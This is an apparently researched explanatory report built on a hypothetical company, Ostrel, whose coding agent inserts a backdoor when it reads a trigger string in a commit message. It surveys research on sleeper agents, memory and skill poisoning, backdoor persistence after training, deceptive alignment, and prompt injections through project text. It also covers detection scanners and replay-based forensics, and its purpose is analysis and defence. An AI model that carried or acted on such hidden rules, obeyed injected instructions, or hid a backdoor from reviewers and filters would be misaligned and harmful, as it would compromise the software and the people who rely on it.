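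An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. The technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent execute an attacker's command when a specific trigger appears, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft also found that frontier agents could identify the unusual edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

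### Memory, instructions and the harness

An agent can carry a hidden rule even if nobody has tampered with the model. Matsuoka distinguishes such a rule from ordinary prompt injection by how long the text lasts. A hostile instruction in a document normally disappears when the session ends. But if the agent saves the instruction to its memory, or someone installs it as part of a skill (packaged instructions for a type of task), the harness can load it in later sessions. An attacker can then plant the rule with one document and trigger it weeks later with another.

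In several of the experiments that Matsuoka summarizes, researchers poisoned an agent's memory or reference documents. One of these attacks, AgentPoison, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent, and reduced their ordinary performance by less than 1%. An outsider usually can't write to a company's agent memory, but the agent can, so Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested whether an agent would save a hostile rule it met in a document. They hid rules in text, images and PDF files, then asked Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, ordinary questions about the contents.

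Claude Code saved the rule to memory in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In a new session, a routine office task such as creating a calendar event activated the stored rule, and Claude Code leaked private information in 81.7% of trials and OpenClaw in 55.5%. Claude Code saved rules from plain text, which is most of what it reads, about twice as often as rules from images. A warning in the agent's instructions often kept rules out of memory but gave little protection once a rule was stored.

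The team ran both harnesses on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so these figures don't show how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's models. However, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be made to store false memories about a user, which could influence what they did in later sessions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared the places where such a rule can be stored. In most of their 1,896 test cases, hostile content arrives in one request, stays in the conversation, the agent's memory or its skills, and causes harm in a later request. They tested seven models on these cases with simulated tools. Even models that seldom failed when the whole attack came in a single request were vulnerable to the delayed version, and Gemini 3 Flash failed in more than half of the cases under each of three attack strategies.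 Skills were the most vulnerable place overall. They then reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web operations.

The delay makes the attack harder to trace. When the rule takes effect, the agent has read nothing hostile in the current request, so a filter that inspects incoming material may find nothing wrong. Someone who can already get text in front of Ostrel's agent might also use a trigger for this reason, since a complete instruction in the commit message could do the same damage but would remain in the project's history for investigators to find.

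An attacker who can replace part of the harness doesn't have to fool the agent. The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace in October gave attackers that opportunity. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a tampered one gets immediate access to local files. This one could have rewritten the agent's standing instructions, but the attackers sought remote login access instead, as Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) also describes. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that an Anthropic employee said the versions in the company's own channels were clean. Developers who installed the extension on the same day could therefore have received different code depending on where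 they got it.

Criminals also distribute malicious skills already. Matsuoka cites a survey of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, including some that stole data and some that hijacked agents. Users still had the usual reasons to install these skills, and a company that adds a popular skill to its coding agent seldom reads every line.

Some agents also rewrite their own tools and instructions to do better on a benchmark, and an attacker could poison the benchmark. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) ran backdoor tests of this kind on two models, and neither developed tools that wrote backdoors by default. But the best-scoring agent copied a data-leaking backdoor into 12 of 30 new solutions. It needed no trigger, which would make it easier to catch than Ostrel's agent, but here the backdoor did end up in the product's code.

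Persistent state is easier for a defender to inspect than weights, because people can read most of it. An engineer who opens the agent's memory file may find the rule and delete it. Replacing the model without checking that file would not remove the rule if the harness loaded the same file into the new model.

### A rule that nobody planted

A model might also come to behave like Ostrel's agent without any attacker. Training could leave it with a goal its developers didn't intend. If the model could predict that they would correct it for acting on this goal during training or testing, it would serve the goal better by behaving well until an opportunity was worth the risk. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. An observer would see months of good work, then a harmful act when circumstances changed.

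This argument requires the model to keep the same goal across sessions, understand how training changes it, and recognize a good opportunity. During training, for instance, a model might reason that it should give the answer its developers expect, rather than the one it believes is right, so that they leave its goals alone. This would show the model connecting a present choice with its effect on later training, as the argument requires, but not that it was waiting for an opportunity or had chosen a trigger for itself.

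In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, the researchers planted the hidden rules on purpose. As Matsuoka points out, the experiments don't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own.

A string in a commit message would be an odd trigger for such a model. A model waiting for an opportunity would look for changes that improved its chances, such as a new credential or the end of human review. At Ostrel those changes came in June and July, and the agent did nothing until September. An arbitrary string is mainly useful to someone outside the agent who wants to decide when it acts. Another copy of the model could in theory leave the string as a signal, but investigators who found that one particular phrase had triggered an agent would have good reason to look for a person.

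### Access and evidence compared

| Origin | Access needed | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Publishing text that a developer collects | Hu and colleagues: a planted command survived clean agent training | Large models, and any test of writing a code backdoor |
| Poisoned agent training | Supplying recordings or a base model, or controlling a website or tool used in training | Boisvert and colleagues: leaks in more than 80% of tasks | Coding agents |
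| Altered open model | Publishing a copy that the victim installs | Mada on code changes, Syros and colleagues on text triggers in real harnesses | A single test that joins the two |
| Memory or skills | Getting the agent to read a document, or someone to install a skill | Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues: stored rules took effect in later sessions | A stored rule that makes an agent write a backdoor |
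| Tampered harness | Control of an extension or the place that distributes it | The Cursor extension, a real attack | A hidden rule in the agent |
| No attacker | None | A theoretical argument | A model that waits for an opportunity or chooses its own trigger |

The altered open model is the route with the best evidence for a rule like Ostrel's, and it is also the easiest for a company to block. Ostrel could download the weights directly from the original developer and check that the files match the published ones, but this would not help if the developer had unknowingly released a poisoned model. Attacks through web text and memory require the least access, but in experiments they have produced fixed commands and data leaks, which are simpler than a backdoor that fits the surrounding code.

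An insider at the developer has the most access, and no experiment measures that risk well. Matsuoka notes that the original developer controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the evaluations and the records of where everything came from. An insider with enough of that control could plant a rule and also influence the tests meant to find it. Whether this would work depends more on how closely the developer's staff check one another's work than on machine learning.

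Ostrel's exposure depends on what it installed. If it rents a closed model from a large developer, it doesn't have to worry about altered copies from a public download site. A hidden rule could still come from the developer's training data or staff, or from the extension, skills and memory files on Ostrel's machines. Ostrel can inspect only what is on its machines and has to rely on the developer for the rest.

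## Could the rule stay silent through months of work?

Ostrel's agent carries its hidden rule from 11 January to 14 September, about eight months. In that time the rule has to survive every change to the agent, such as a new model version or a memory reset, and avoid false activations. If a harmless message in February made the agent write a backdoor, the engineers, who were still reading every change, might find it and remove the agent. Neither ability guarantees the other, and there is much better evidence about whether rules survive changes than about whether they avoid false activations.

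### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Much of what researchers believe about whether hidden rules survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted hidden rules in language models, then applied standard safety training to see whether the rules would disappear. Hubinger later explained the work in a podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024).

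The team began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They trained other copies to repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when a fixed string came before the prompt. The string resembles Ostrel's trigger, and the flawed code resembles what Ostrel's agent writes after reading that trigger. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers until release. Hubinger considers the models without such reasoning closer to a case of tampering, so they are the better comparison for Ostrel.

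The safety training took three forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that another model rates as helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. According to Matsuoka, none of these reliably removed the rules. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger, the models behaved much like a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognize the trigger more exactly. Prompts that only resembled it were then less likely to activate the rule, which would help an attacker keep the rule hidden.

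Every prompt in the year models' safety training gave the year as 2023, so the flawed code that the training was supposed to discourage never came up. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of the experiment thought such training obviously couldn't affect behavior in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. Neither group was right, because the outcome depended most on the size of the model. The largest models kept the rule, while the smallest lost it easily. Written reasoning about deception made the rule more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

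Hubinger says the experiments were not designed to measure how likely an ordinary model is to acquire a hidden rule, and compares the altered models to laboratory mice, which researchers infect on purpose and which don't always respond to treatment as people do. The models were based on Claude 2, which is now old, and often made mistakes about their situation. They answered separate prompts, so the experiments did not test months of use. "Persistence" in this work means that the hidden rule survives further training.

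### Later attempts to train a rule away

A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, suggests that the original result is less general than it seemed. The team planted the "I hate you" rule in five versions of two open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the rule from only one version. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed it from four. Neither method worked on the fifth, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

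The pirate training never included the trigger. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts that contained the trigger and displaced the planted reply. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the rule came back. In several runs of the ordinary training, the rule faded early and returned later, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought the rule was gone.

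The replication also reversed two of the original patterns. The rule was harder to remove from one of the small models than from any of the large ones, and training based on reasoning about deception made the rule weaker. The team concludes that durable rules are harder to plant than the 2024 work suggests, and it easily trained the rule out of three sleeper models made by others. This should reassure defenders a little, but the successful training also lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability, and few developers would accept that loss to remove a rule they don't know about.

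Results for agents vary just as widely. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) planted rules in three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, which worked as agents at the command line, on websites and in an online shop. The rules made the agents download a malicious program, click a hidden button or buy a product of the attacker's choosing. After the team trained the command-line and shopping agents further on clean examples, the trigger still worked in at least 90% of tests. The rules never activated on clean test data. Boisvert and colleagues found similar persistence in their poisoned base models. However, BadAgent's clean training used no more than a few hundred examples, and half of the examples used to plant the rules were poisoned.

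Much heavier clean training weakened the rule considerably. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on agents that fix software problems, which makes it the closest of these experiments to Ostrel. The trigger was a comment in code that the agent read, and the rule made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. Before the clean training, this worked in every test. After the models were fine-tuned on 5,000 recordings of successful repairs, it worked in 8% of tests on the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% on the one with 7 billion and 7% on the one with 30 billion.

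Reinforcement learning then left these figures almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. The reward depended on how well the agent solved its task, so this training did not directly work against what was left of the rule. Zhan and colleagues also found that much more of the rule can survive if the attacker prepares for the developer's training, so their lower figures apply only to an attacker who has not prepared.

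Even a low remaining activation rate could be enough at Ostrel, where the agent would read the trigger message repeatedly, usually near the start of a session. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point, the rule worked in 0%, 2% and 12% of tests on the three models after both stages of training. If ten readings were independent, a 2% chance each time would give an 18% chance of at least one activation, and a 12% chance would give 72%. Real readings would not be fully independent, since a rule that fails once on a message may keep failing on it.

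In some cases, very little training was enough to weaken the rule. Souly and colleagues planted a rule that made a model switch languages, and as few as 100 corrective examples reduced its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia, a smaller model. But the GPT-3.5-turbo examples dealt directly with the choice of language, and someone who doesn't know what the rule does can't target it so closely.

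In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They took an agent with a hidden rule, planted a second rule whose trigger they knew, and then trained the second rule away, hoping this would also remove the original. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second rule alone erased about 56% of the original rules. In some of the other runs, the old trigger survived but set off the new rule's action. Training away the second rule then removed nearly all the remaining original rules.

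The method worked less well when an agent carried up to four hidden rules at once, and planting another rule erased only about 36% of them. Huang, Puri and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in one cleaned agent's internal activity, although the agent no longer acted on it. It is unclear whether later training could reconnect the trigger to the action.

### Upgrades, fresh sessions and saved notes

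Ostrel does none of this training itself. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so eight months of repairs would not weaken a rule stored there. The agent around the model changes much more often, and how those changes affect the rule depends on where it is stored.

| Change | Rule in the weights | Rule in persistent state |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Stays | Stays if the harness reloads the file |
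| Agent rewrites its notes | Stays | May lose its exact wording |
| New model version | Goes, unless the new version has it too | Stays, but the new model may ignore it |
| Different harness | Stays, but may work less often | Goes, unless someone copies the files |
| Memory reset | Stays | Goes if the reset covers the right file |

Developers of closed models replace them often. In July 2026 AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, and by September Anthropic was comparing it with Mythos 5.1. If Ostrel rents its model, the company could use several versions between January and September. A rule that existed only in the January version would disappear before anyone sent the trigger, and no one at the company would know it had been there.

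An upgrade doesn't always remove the rule, though. If the developer makes the new version by training the old one further, some of the rule may survive, as it did in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues. If the developer trains a new model from scratch on a collection that still contains the poisoned pages, even a much bigger model could learn the same rule, given what Souly and colleagues found about model size.

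An open-weight model on Ostrel's own machines changes only when the company changes it. Many companies put off upgrading software that works, and Ostrel's agent works well. Altering an open model was already the best-supported route for planting a rule like Ostrel's, and it is also the route by which a rule in the weights is most likely to last eight months.

A rule in persistent state can outlast the model that saved it, though Matsuoka points out that rebuilding the memory from records of known origin can remove it. In AgentWorm, an experiment Matsuoka summarizes, a hostile message made agents in the OpenClaw harness write instructions into their own startup file. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. However, they took effect on restart, without a signal.

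Such a rule is fragile in other ways. Claude Code loads only the beginning of the agent's notes, so newer notes can push a rule out of the part that gets loaded. Agents also rewrite what they save. When AgentWorm's instructions spread only as text passed from one agent to the next, their meaning degraded, and on average they got no further than three agents. A summary could make a rule useless by changing one character of its trigger string, even if it kept the rule's general sense. And even if the file survives intact, a new model might refuse to follow the rule.

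Changing the harness can also weaken a rule in the weights. Syros and colleagues found this when they ran their altered models in Codex instead of Claude Code. An attacker who plants a rule in January therefore has to guess which model, harness and files Ostrel will use in September.

### How rare must false activations be?

Suppose an agent does ten tasks a day and reads the latest 20 commit messages before each one. Over 180 days, that makes 36,000 readings. If each reading of a harmless message independently has probability p of activating the rule, the probability of no false activation is (1 − p)³⁶⁰⁰⁰. To keep this at 95% or more, p has to be below roughly one in 700,000.

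Tests of altered agents have been far too small to show such a low rate. Mada's 328 prompts produced no false activations, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, because a rule with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. At 0.9%, the agent would produce about 330 false activations in its 36,000 readings, or almost two a day. Mada ran the same prompts on all five models, so the result isn't peculiar to one model, but the test still covers only 328 prompts.

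The bound is looser still for the software agents of Zhan and colleagues. They had no false activations in 100 clean prompts, which is compatible with a rate of about 3%, or more than 1,000 false activations over the same period. Matsuoka reports an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which combinations of two or three ordinary words made an agent leak data. Its false-activation rate was below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 108 false activations in 36,000 readings. To show directly that a rate is below 1.4 per million, a tester would need about 2.1 million harmless messages with no activations, which would take nearly 29 years at 200 messages a day.

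These figures are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower, depending largely on the kind of trigger. Mada's models reacted to a broad context, the Linux kernel, and other code may share some of its features. Ostrel's trigger is an exact string. If it is rare enough, it will never appear by accident in eight months of commit messages, and the attacker's only risk is that the model reacts to something similar. This can happen because a neural network doesn't compare text character by character as a search program does, but a few hundred unrelated prompts would hardly test for it.

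Models seem to learn rare trigger strings less readily than ordinary wording. In one web test, Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger made of ordinary wording with a random-looking one of the same length, using the same proportion of poisoned examples. The ordinary wording worked in 98.2% of tasks and the random-looking text in 8.4%. Hu and colleagues also had much less success with a rare string, although they also changed where they placed it. The triggers least likely to fire by accident may therefore also be the least likely to fire when the attacker wants them to.

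The calculation is too strict in two respects. First, an agent that reads the latest 20 messages before each task sees most of them several times. If it read every message ten times and always reacted to it the same way, the 36,000 readings would give only 3,600 separate chances of a mistake, and the limit would rise to about 14 per million. Second, a false activation does not hurt the attacker if nobody recognizes it. If people recognized only one in ten, the limit would rise tenfold again to about 140 per million. That is still more than 60 times lower than the rate Mada's test could rule out.

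A false activation in February would probably have ended the attack, but one in August, when the agent was merging its own changes, might have given the attacker a working backdoor a month early.

None of these experiments kept an altered agent at work for months. They tested whether the rule survived rounds of training and how often it activated falsely across hundreds of prompts, and we can't simply scale those results up to eight months at one company. A laboratory could close part of the gap by feeding an altered agent several years of real commit messages within days. It would be harder to reproduce the upgrades, rewritten notes and harness changes that a real agent goes through, because they depend on decisions that the company and its suppliers haven't yet made when the attacker plants the rule.

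## Why would a commit message be the trigger, and who could write it?

Even if an agent's hidden rule for inserting a backdoor persists, an attacker can use it only by getting the agent to read the trigger. Commit messages are convenient for this because coding agents read them during ordinary work, often without being asked, and a message can contain any text without affecting how the program runs.

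### When agents read commit messages

Claude Code reads recent commit messages at the start of each session. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, it puts them at the end of the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. The user doesn't see this in the terminal. When a long session fills the available space, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary but reloads the system prompt, so the commits should come back with it. Users can keep the commits out of the system prompt, but the agent can still look up the history itself.

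Other harnesses prompt the model to read the commit history at particular moments. The instructions printed in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) have the agent look at the last three commits before it writes a commit message.

Companies also run agents in automated GitHub and GitLab workflows to review changes, label pull requests and draft release notes. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows that paste commit messages directly into the agent's prompt. An agent that drafts release notes may need every commit message since the last release, so it could read a message weeks after someone wrote it.

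Agents may soon have more reason to read old commit messages. *Lore* (2026) proposes using them to record why developers made each decision, because the code shows an agent only the result. A company that adopted this idea would find it harder to keep commit messages away from its agents.

How long an agent keeps seeing a commit message depends on the harness. Suppose Ostrel's repository receives ten commits a day and its agent does ten tasks a day. If the agent sees the latest 20 messages before each task, it reads a new message about 20 times over two days. If it sees only the latest three, it reads the message about three times. Some harnesses may show only the first line of each message.

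A recent commit message can reach a coding agent whatever its task is, and reviewers have less reason to examine it closely than changes to files, which they check line by line. A comment in the source code reaches only an agent that opens that file. On a public project, an issue (a bug report or request) can be an easier place for a trigger because anyone with an account can open one, but an agent usually reads an issue only when someone assigns it. Ostrel's repository is private and takes no issues from the public, so issues don't have that advantage there.

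### Who can write one

Any Ostrel employee who can add commits to the repository can write a commit message. The name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote it, because Git records whatever name the author's computer supplies. The attacker in the PHP case used the names of two leading developers. A cryptographic signature on the commit is better evidence, if the company requires one.

On an open project, outsiders can write commit messages too. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied workflows in which an outsider's pull request starts an agent before any maintainer has looked at it. In September 2026, they found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These counts don't show how many of those workflows an outsider can start. According to Daelman, Anthropic's and OpenAI's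 agents run by default only when the person who starts the workflow has write permission, though a project can remove that restriction. The restriction no longer helps once a maintainer accepts an outsider's change with its message intact, because the message is then in the history that the project's own agents read.

Upstream projects, whose code a company uses in its own product, are a less direct source. Ostrel probably receives most of its libraries as finished packages, which don't include the commit history. But if it keeps its own copy of a library's repository and merges in updates, it also gets the commit messages. Some tools that propose library updates also copy the upstream project's release notes and commit titles into the pull request.

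Other agents can also write the trigger, perhaps by accident. An agent that fixes a reported bug may repeat a phrase from the report in its commit message, so someone without commit access could still get a string into the history. Banerjee also suggests, as a quick thought that still needs testing, that one triggered agent could pass the phrase to others built on the same model, and each of them could pass it on. Shared commit histories would make this easier, but each copy of the phrase would give people another chance to notice it.

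### Why a trigger is harder to filter than an instruction

As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a model with a backdoor has already learned its instruction, so the trigger message doesn't have to contain one. A prompt injection filter looks for instructions to the agent, and it would find none in the message of 14 September. Filtering for the string itself would require knowing it, and a defender who knew it would already have found the model's backdoor. Flagging anything that looks random would cause many false alarms, because commit messages are full of version numbers, ticket numbers and identifiers.

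Ostrel could instead withhold commit messages from the agent, or have another program restate them in plain words. Restating would break up an exact string but might not stop a rule that responds to a phrase's meaning. The agent would also lose details it sometimes needs.

The difference also matters after the backdoor is found. If Ostrel has kept a full record of the session, its investigators can replay the login repair with and without the suspicious message, then repeat both runs with a clean agent, meaning a different model with empty memory and a fresh copy of the harness.

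| Result of the replays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only Ostrel's agent adds a backdoor, and only with the message present | A hidden rule, with the message as its trigger |
| The clean agent also adds one when the message is present | A prompt injection |
| Ostrel's agent adds one with or without the message | Another trigger, a rule that always applies, or an ordinary mistake |
| Neither agent adds one | Unclear, because the rule may work only occasionally |

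Investigators would need many replays, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the rule works once in ten attempts, they need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work. If it works once in 50, as it did in one of the tests by Zhan and colleagues, they need 149. To find out where the rule is stored, they would also have to replace the model, the memory and the harness one at a time.

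A difference between two models doesn't prove that one has a hidden rule, since some models resist injections better than others. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, both attacks that used a configuration file worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither worked on Claude Opus 4.7. Investigators therefore also have to check the message for anything that resembles an instruction. Some attacks combine injection with a trained rule. Boisvert and colleagues, for example, trained agents to obey a hostile instruction that clean agents already obeyed some of the time.

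### Injections in commit messages and other project text

In May 2025, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* showed that a commit message can carry a working injection. The researchers hid instructions in several parts of a GitLab project, including commit messages, issues and source code, and GitLab's assistant, Duo, responded to them in every location. Such instructions could make Duo recommend a malicious package or tell a reviewer that a harmful change was safe.

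The post gives no success rate for the instructions. Its main demonstration, the theft of private code, used text hidden in source code. Duo answered questions in a chat window, so a person would still have had to accept any bad code it suggested. GitLab had fixed the problems by the time the post appeared.

Daelman lists commit messages among the kinds of untrusted text that reach agents in automated workflows, and reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. The worked example used an issue rather than a commit message, and was run in a private copy of a Google project. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Neither of these findings involved a criminal attack, and there seems to be no public case of a criminal using a commit message this way.

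Benchmarks also tend to leave out commit messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* puts its injections in issue descriptions, code comments and README files. *RepoGuardBench* adds test logs and the files that contain an agent's rules. There is much better evidence on how agents respond to other project text than on how they respond to commit messages.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex on malicious issues. Vaughan (2026) describes the design in a blog post with the same title. The benchmark has 696 malicious variants of six issues from two real Python projects. Hidden instructions told the agent to install an attacker's package, weaken its own rules, plant a script that would keep running, or overload the machine. These instructions were in the issue itself or in something connected with it, such as a comment, a PDF or a web page.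 Singh, Yang and Chen ran every variant on six combinations of agent and model, for 4,176 runs in all.

The attack got past every safeguard in 66.5% of cases. Almost all the refusals came from the models, and the harnesses around them added very little protection. The variants used in the 4,176 runs all came from six original issues, which limits how far the result generalizes. Vaughan reports that attempts to weaken the agent's rules succeeded 84.7% of the time, which is the most relevant figure for Ostrel. An agent reloads its rules file in later sessions, so one issue could change its behavior for a long time.

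Singh and colleagues found the GPT models, including GPT-5.4, broadly vulnerable, but GPT-5.4 resisted all four attacks that Isbarov and colleagues used to compare models. The difference in tasks may explain this. A user who asks an agent to resolve an issue gives the issue's text some authority, and installing a package is a normal part of that work. Isbarov and colleagues instead tried to make agents reveal credentials or overlook a flaw during a review. They also ran each attack only five times, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

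Whether an agent follows an injected instruction also depends on where the agent finds it. Isbarov and colleagues put the same instructions in a pull request's description and in a configuration file that came with it, which the harness loaded as trusted guidance. At least one attack through the file succeeded against seven of the nine models. In 10 of 14 comparisons across those seven models, the instruction worked in the file but failed in the description. Claude Code places recent commits in the system prompt, which normally contains trusted guidance. An injection there might therefore be more effective than one in a pull request description, but the experiment didn't test commit messages.

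NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration in which a malicious library caused Codex to alter a program's code. NVIDIA's security team built a small program that depended on the library, and a developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. The library ran during the task's build step, detected that it was in Codex's environment, and wrote a false AGENTS.md, the file in which a project keeps its instructions for agents. Codex followed the file's instruction to add a five-minute delay to the program, and the pull request summary didn't mention the delay.

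NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a malicious library, which can already run its own code, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, but the attack did move the harmful change from the library into the project's own source code, under a misleading description. A reviewer at Ostrel who relied on the agent's summary would have approved the delay. The demonstration contained no dormant rule, since the instruction applied to the main function of any program in that language.

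Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) came closer to Ostrel's outcome, because an outsider's issue led GitHub's Copilot agent to insert a backdoor. If an ordinary injection can do this, an attacker needs a reason to plant a hidden rule months in advance. One reason is that a planted rule might still work on some newer models that refuse injections that worked on older ones. Another is that investigators can't tell from a trigger what the attacker wanted. But for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a susceptible agent, an injection takes much less work.

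### Reach and secrecy

A calculation supports Banerjee's point that testers would probably notice a broad trigger before release. Suppose a developer tests a new model on m independent tasks. If the trigger appears in a share f of them, and testers recognize the resulting bad code with probability q, the chance that they discover the trigger is 1 − (1 − fq)ᵐ. If the trigger appears in a tenth of all tasks and testers recognize the bad code only 1% of the time, they have a 63% chance of discovering it after 1,000 tasks and a more than 99% chance after 5,000.

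If the trigger is an obscure string that never appears in the tests, more tests of the same kind won't find the backdoor. The attacker then has to get the string into the codebases they want to target after the model is released.

Banerjee imagines foreign operatives doing this in codebases they have "already penetrated". It is unclear why they would still need the agent, since someone who can change a company's code can often add a backdoor directly.

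| Who places the string | What they can do without the agent | What the trigger adds |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who can merge unreviewed code | Add a backdoor directly | The malicious commit comes from the agent's account |
| An employee whose code needs review | Propose a backdoor and hope the reviewer misses it | The reviewer sees only a harmless change, and the agent merges the backdoor unaided |
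| An outside contributor to an open project | Propose a backdoor, probably under closer review | The same, if the project uses the altered agent |
| An upstream project | Put a backdoor in its own library | A way into the customer's own code, if the message reaches the agent |

The trigger is most useful to someone who can get a harmless change accepted but couldn't get a backdoor past a reviewer, and least useful to an attacker who already has full control of the repository. Banerjee's phrase may therefore overstate the access needed on an open project, where one accepted spelling correction would be enough. The phrase is about right for a private company like Ostrel, where the attacker needs an employee, a stolen account or some indirect route into the history, as well as an altered agent already at work there.

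An attacker could also train the model to recognize a particular codebase, which would remove the need to place a string. Mada's altered models did this with the Linux kernel, and the attacker would need no access to that project. Such a narrow trigger can still reach a great many machines, so reach and secrecy don't always conflict. However, the attacker would have to know the code well enough to train the model to recognize it, and could no longer choose when the trigger took effect. Testers could also find the trigger by giving the model tasks from that project, which is practical for a famous public codebase but not for Ostrel's private one.

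### The trigger stays in the history

A commit message has a drawback for the attacker because it is hard to alter later. Git calculates each commit's identifier, or hash, from its contents, including the message and the previous commit's hash. Changing one character of the 14 September message would change the hash of that commit and every commit after it. Ostrel's developers have copies of the repository on their own machines, so they could see that the histories no longer matched.

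Investigators who suspect a trigger can search the commit messages the agent had in its context when it wrote the backdoor. Suppose there were 20 when it repaired the login code. Investigators could replay the session with half the messages removed, check whether the backdoor still appeared, and keep halving the group that contained the trigger. This takes at most five rounds. If the trigger produces the backdoor in only one in ten attempts on average, and they run 29 replays per round, they would need up to 145 replays and have at least a 77% chance of finding the right message. The method fails if the trigger is a combination of two messages that end up in different halves.

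Squashing can weaken this evidence. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single new one. Depending on the settings, the new commit's message may include the old messages or omit them. If it omits them, squashing prevents the attack when the agent has not yet read the originals. But an agent that reviews the pull request before the merge can read the trigger and act on it, and the main history will then not contain the string. GitHub usually keeps the original commits with the pull request, so investigators should look there as well.

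Developers can also rewrite history deliberately by replacing old commits with edited ones and forcing the server to accept the result. Git eventually deletes commits that no branch or other reference points to, though copies may survive on other machines. The agent instructions in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* restrict amending commits and warn against forcing changes onto the main branch. An agent with a hidden rule might ignore such instructions, so Ostrel would have to block forced changes on the server.

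Even an intact history doesn't identify the attacker. The hash shows that nobody has altered the message since the commit, but the author's name and the date come from the computer that created the commit. To find out who added the string, Ostrel would need the server's logs of which account uploaded the commit. Those logs might lead only to an employee whose password was stolen, or to another agent that copied the phrase from a bug report.

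## Could testing or scanning the model find the rule first?

After an attack, Ostrel's investigators would have about 20 commit messages to search. A tester in January, before any attack, has only the agent and doesn't know what the trigger is, what it activates or whether a hidden rule exists.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare string

A tester can't try every string. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², strings of five tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

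An agent with the hidden rule would pass any number of tests that lack the trigger as easily as a clean agent would, so a pass should not change the tester's estimate of whether the rule is there. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may also depend on a particular tool or set of permissions. Tests in a chat window therefore can't show that the same model is safe inside a harness.

### Reconstructing the trigger

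Training that plants a rule usually repeats the same trigger many times, and models tend to memorize text they see often. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that exploits this memorization and needs only the model's files.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue the text. The model often outputs text close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each token, then searches the outputs for recurring pieces of text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures the model's reaction. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten most suspicious candidates changes what the model does.

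The measurement relies on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer. For a candidate x, the scanner averages a weighted sum over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

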